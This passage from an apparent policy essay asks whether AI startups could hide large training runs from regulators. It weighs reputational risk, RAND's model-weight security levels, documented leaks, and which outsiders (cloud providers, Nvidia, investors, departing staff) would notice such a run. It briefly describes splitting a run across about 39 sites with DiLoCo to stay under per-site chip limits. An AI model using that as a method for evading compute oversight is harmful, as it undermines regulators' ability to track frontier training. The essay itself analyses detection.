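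Criticism changed what xAI published. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, and researchers at rival labs complained publicly. xAI published a model card in August, and it now promises on its *Trust & Safety* page to publish one for each of its frontier models. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers still found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, so the improvement may be mainly in documentation.

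The leading labs have not suffered much for weakening their promises either. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened earlier promises to pause development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the institute's finding as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding. Anthropic still kept first place in the index, and its spending on compute has kept growing.

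A company can lose a lot of money when customers stop trusting its honesty or discretion. Scale AI prepared training data for several competing labs. When Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025, Google, its largest customer, planned to leave, reportedly because it feared that Meta would learn about its research. Google had expected to pay Scale about $200 million that year. Scale laid off 14% of its staff in July.

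The scorecards mostly measure carelessness and lack of disclosure, which customers can see before they buy. Hiding a training run would be a lie, and if it were discovered, customers would wonder what else the company had lied about. Scale's loss is therefore probably a better guide than DeepSeek's popularity to what would happen to a startup caught hiding one.

Startups differ in how much they could lose by hiding training to avoid reporting rules. Reflection has agreements to supply its models to the US Departments of Energy and War, and its investors valued it at $25 billion in April. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, relays a Financial Times report that Nvidia has discussed increasing its investment in Reflection or buying it. A buyer's lawyers would ask for training records, and a government department could cancel a contract with little explanation, so Reflection would risk losing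 far more by hiding training than it would spend on following the rules.

Safe Superintelligence has no customers and depends on a few investors, its chip supplier and the researchers it wants to hire. Its investors have already accepted that they will see no product for years. Researchers may be harder to satisfy, because they can quickly find other jobs.

### Security levels and leaks

The standard scale for judging how well a lab protects its models comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. It has five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker that a lab at that level could probably stop.

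| Level | Attacker | Typical resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gang or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operation by a leading state agency | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operation by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

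A company that follows normal good practice reaches about SL2. For SL3, Nevo and colleagues recommend keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely controlled systems, limiting who can access them, and running a programme against dishonest insiders. They think SL5 is impossible today without government help.

A startup has good reason to aim for SL3, because a gang with $1 million could steal a model that, even at the European threshold, cost $27 million to train. But reaching SL3 takes specialists, and a company of forty people would have to choose between hiring them and hiring researchers. Very little public information exists about how many security staff these startups employ. Eight of the 13 companies in the transparency index describe how they protect their weights, and Wan and colleagues credit the index with prompting some of them to do so. These descriptions don't prove that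 the protection works. Startups that publish their weights, as Reflection and Thinking Machines do, only have to protect the models they haven't released.

Splitting a training run across sites to avoid regulators makes SL3 harder to reach, because with DiLoCo every site holds a full copy of the model. A hidden run of 10^25 FLOP under a limit of 16 chips per site would need about 39 sites, and a thief could steal the weights from any of them.

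The security company Wiz reported in November 2025 that 65% of the 50 leading private AI companies it checked had leaked passwords or access keys on GitHub, where programmers share code. Earlier that year, Wiz found a publicly accessible DeepSeek database containing more than a million log entries, including users' chats.

Two leaks exposed unreleased models. In January 2024 an unknown model appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive admitted that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. In May 2025 the journalist Brian Krebs reported that an xAI employee had left a key on GitHub for about two months. The key gave access to at least 60 private models, including unreleased versions of Grok and some that seemed to be for SpaceX and Tesla.

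Weak security therefore makes it harder to keep a model secret, but whether a leak becomes public depends on who finds it. Wiz publishes its findings. A state that steals the weights has good reason to say nothing, and a criminal would probably ask for money first, as Uber's hackers did. None of the leaks revealed how many FLOP a model's training had used, although a thief who reached the training logs would learn that too.

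A small company can maintain strict secrecy. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that Safe Superintelligence, then with about 20 staff, asked job candidates to leave their phones in a signal-blocking container and discouraged employees from mentioning the company on LinkedIn.

### Who outside the company would know

A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, but it cannot always tell whether the customer is training one model, running many experiments or answering users' questions. Reflection's suppliers are public because news outlets reported the contracts. Reflection agreed in June to pay SpaceX $6.3 billion for access to chips at Colossus 2, and in July it agreed to a $1 billion deal with Nebius. At the price estimated earlier, $6.3 billion would pay for about 23 runs of 10^26 FLOP. SpaceX owns xAI, so a direct competitor can see roughly how much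 compute Reflection has.

Cloud companies promise their customers confidentiality and have reason to protect large ones, but they also like to advertise. In April 2025, Google revealed through its marketing that it was supplying its own chips to Safe Superintelligence, the most secretive startup in this tier.

Chip makers know less about individual runs, but Nvidia often helps its customers build and tune their clusters. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines trained Inkling on Nvidia's latest systems under a partnership between the two companies. Nvidia would probably notice a large run by such a customer, and where it is also an investor, it would have a financial reason not to disclose the run.

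Investors see the accounts, but they would lose money if a scandal hurt the company, so they might prefer to make the founder fix the problem quietly. Data suppliers, the building's owner and outside testers each know a little more, but probably none of them could work out the size of the training run alone.

Former employees know the most and have the least reason to protect the company. Safe Superintelligence's chief executive and co-founder, Daniel Gross, left for Meta in the summer of 2025, about a year after the company began. Thinking Machines lost one co-founder to Meta that October and two more to OpenAI in January 2026. Confidentiality agreements forbid them from sharing trade secrets, but in California such agreements cannot stop anyone from reporting a suspected crime to the authorities. Any startup that hid a training run would have to assume that some of its staff on the run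 would join a competitor within two years.
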